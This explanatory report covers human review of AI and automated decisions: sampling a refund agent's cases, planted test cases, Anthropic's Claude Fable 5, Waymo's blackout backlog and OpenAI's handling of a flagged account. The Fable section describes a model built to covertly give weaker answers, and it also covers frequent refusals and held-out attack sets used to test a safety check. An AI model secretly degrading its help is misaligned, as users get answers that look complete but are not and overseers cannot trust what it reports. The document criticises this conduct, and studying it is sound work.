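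The shop could pick 300 of the 9,500 cleared cases at random and have managers review them without seeing what the agent decided. If the managers find 6 that should have been escalated, the estimated error rate for cleared cases is 2%, or about 190 cases. Suppose they also conclude that 310 of the 500 escalated cases needed a manager.

| | Agent escalated | Agent decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a manager | 310 | About 190 |
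| Did not need a manager | 190 | About 9,310 |

The agent therefore escalated about 310 of the 500 cases that needed a manager, or 62%. Because the sample had only 300 cases, the number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 410. Even if the managers had found no missed cases in the sample, there could still be up to about 95 among the 9,500.

A shop that worries most about larger refunds can sample them more heavily, but it must then weight each group's results by the group's size. Say 9,000 of the cleared cases are for less than $50 and 500 are for $50 to $100. Managers check 150 from each group and find 1 mistake among the small refunds and 9 among the larger ones. That implies about 60 mistakes among the small refunds and 30 among the larger ones, or 90 in total. If the shop pooled the two samples instead, 10 mistakes in 300 cases would give an estimate of 317.

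Software that the agent can't influence should choose the sample. The shop can't rely on complaints instead, because a customer who receives money by mistake is unlikely to report it. Reviewing cases after payment is enough to measure the error rate. Reviewing them before payment can also prevent losses, but it makes honest customers wait.

### Planted cases and limits on workload

If managers overlook mistakes in the sample of cleared cases, the estimate of missed cases will be too low. The shop can correct for this by mixing in invented claims with known flaws. If managers catch 30 of 50 planted mistakes, they probably miss about 40% of the real ones too. The estimate of 190 missed cases then rises to about 320, assuming that planted mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones and that managers don't mark sound decisions as mistakes.

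The people who write the agent's rules shouldn't see all the planted cases in advance. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks and kept one set hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check against the attacks it had seen, the check caught about half of the hidden attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Without the hidden set, Anthropic could not have known whether the improvement extended beyond the attacks it had studied.

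Planted cases can also help set a limit on each reviewer's workload. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention and training them to recognize signs of fatigue. The shop could decide when to rotate reviewers by comparing how many planted mistakes they catch at different points in the day. Suppose managers catch 45 of 50 planted mistakes in their first 20 reviews of the day, but only 30 of 50 after that. A limit of 20 reviews would then be reasonable, with a lower limit on days with unusually long cases.

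The limit has to cover all the work. With 500 escalations, 300 sampled cases and 100 planted ones a month, managers have about 30 reviews a day. One manager with a limit of 20 a day can't do them all, but two could do them and take 10 more on a busy day. If more than that arrive, the shop needs a plan, such as calling in a third manager or telling customers that their refunds will take longer. It should not drop the sampled cases to save time, because it would then stop measuring mistakes when tired managers and long queues make them more likely.

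### Weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with safeguards for several kinds of risky request. If a user asked about dangerous work in cybersecurity or biology, Fable openly passed the request to a weaker model. If the request concerned building the most advanced AI models, Fable answered it but was designed to give less effective help without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes this policy from the original system card, the safety document published with the model. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

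The original document stated that Fable would not fall back to a different model, and the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first safeguard changed Claude's own capabilities while it was running. A developer who checked which model had answered would therefore have found nothing unusual. Some coverage, including Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), nevertheless described the policy as a hidden fallback to another model.

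*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics, including safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. The company apologized the next day. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers would receive a reason for the refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which, by Anthropic's account, allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. That is an advantage, and Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after the change. But outsiders couldn't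 check the false-positive claim while the safeguard was hidden. In a million requests, 0.03% is 300, and the users who sent them would not have known that there was anything to report.

The fault was that users received deliberately weakened answers that looked complete, with no reason given. Such answers are partly completed at best. Reviewer capacity was not a factor, since no person was supposed to review these requests. Some critics also disagreed with the rule itself. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal altogether, but the company kept the restriction and made it visible.

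When fallbacks are visible, testers can also measure how much they lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards. If the fallbacks had been hidden, a tester might have concluded that Fable was less capable.

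Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how fallbacks work for the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When a safety check triggers a switch to a weaker model, users see a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. But the checks also read files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false positive can affect many later answers.

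### Waymo's questions during a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to continue. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. A surge in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion in some places. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

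The main fault was too little reviewer capacity for a sudden surge. The rule for when to request review also contributed, since Waymo had adopted it during early deployment and says it is now adapting the rule to its current scale. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or staff, or the waiting times, so outsiders can't tell whether more reviewers would have been enough.

The queueing model described earlier assumes that cases arrive independently, but a blackout makes many cars send requests at once. Suppose reviewers can handle 60 cases an hour and normally receive 30. If 120 an hour arrive for two hours, the backlog reaches 120 cases and takes another four hours to clear once arrivals return to normal. The reviewers would still be busy for only 63% of the day, so a daily average would not reveal the overload. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan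 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes this kind of overload among the failures to plan for, describing it as oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This makes sense because the questions had a common cause. A shop could use its reason codes to spot common causes too. If 300 cases arrive within an hour with the code `TOOL_FAILED`, the payment system is probably down, and one manager can decide what to do about all of them. Reviewing them one by one would take hours and produce the same answer each time.

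When the cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. Waymo doesn't report how often a reviewer's answer prevented a mistake, so we can't tell from its account how much safety the change gives up. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Knowing that the power is out would help less in an earthquake, because the roads might be damaged too.

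### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it for policy violations and a possible referral to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed two family members and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that, based on what the company could see in June, it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its rules required for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that staff had considered a referral.

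According to OpenAI, the referral threshold was at fault. The automated system had found the account and a person had reviewed it, and nothing in the letter suggests that reviewers were overloaded. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, method and time. Under the newer rules, the company would refer the same account.

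Lawsuits against OpenAI allege a different failure, in which the company's safety team recommended a referral and its leaders overruled the team (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit similarly alleges that the leaders applied a "higher threshold" than the reviewers had (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI denies one of them, that its chief global affairs officer was involved in the decision.

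If the allegations are true, the reviewers recognized the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. A log that held only the final decision, "banned, not referred", would look the same if the reviewers had seen no serious threat. To show the difference, it would need separate entries for the reviewers' recommendation, the final decision, who made it and why. The shop should likewise record when a store manager overrules a shift manager, because training the shift manager won't correct the store manager's mistake.

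Banning the account also did nothing about any danger outside ChatGPT. The owner used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after their name became public. A company should therefore decide separately whether to close an account and whether to tell someone who can intervene.

A lower threshold would catch more real threats, but it would also send the police to more harmless people. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 flagged accounts belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 accounts, including 4 of the 10, and a looser one refers 1,000, including 8. The looser rule finds four more attackers and reports 946 more harmless people. Some people in distress might then stop talking to the chatbot for fear that it would bring the police to their door. The user in the study by Tang and colleagues had the same fear about calling a crisis line. Whether a referral is worth making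 also depends on what the police can do with it, and the public record doesn't show whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting.

One terrible case is enough to show that the old rule could miss a real threat, but not to determine where the new threshold should be. OpenAI has committed to periodically reassessing the thresholds of its automated systems. It could also have outside experts review a random sample of the cases its staff decided not to refer, with strict protection for users' privacy. The experts should see only what the first reviewers saw, because warning signs look much clearer to someone who knows what happened next.
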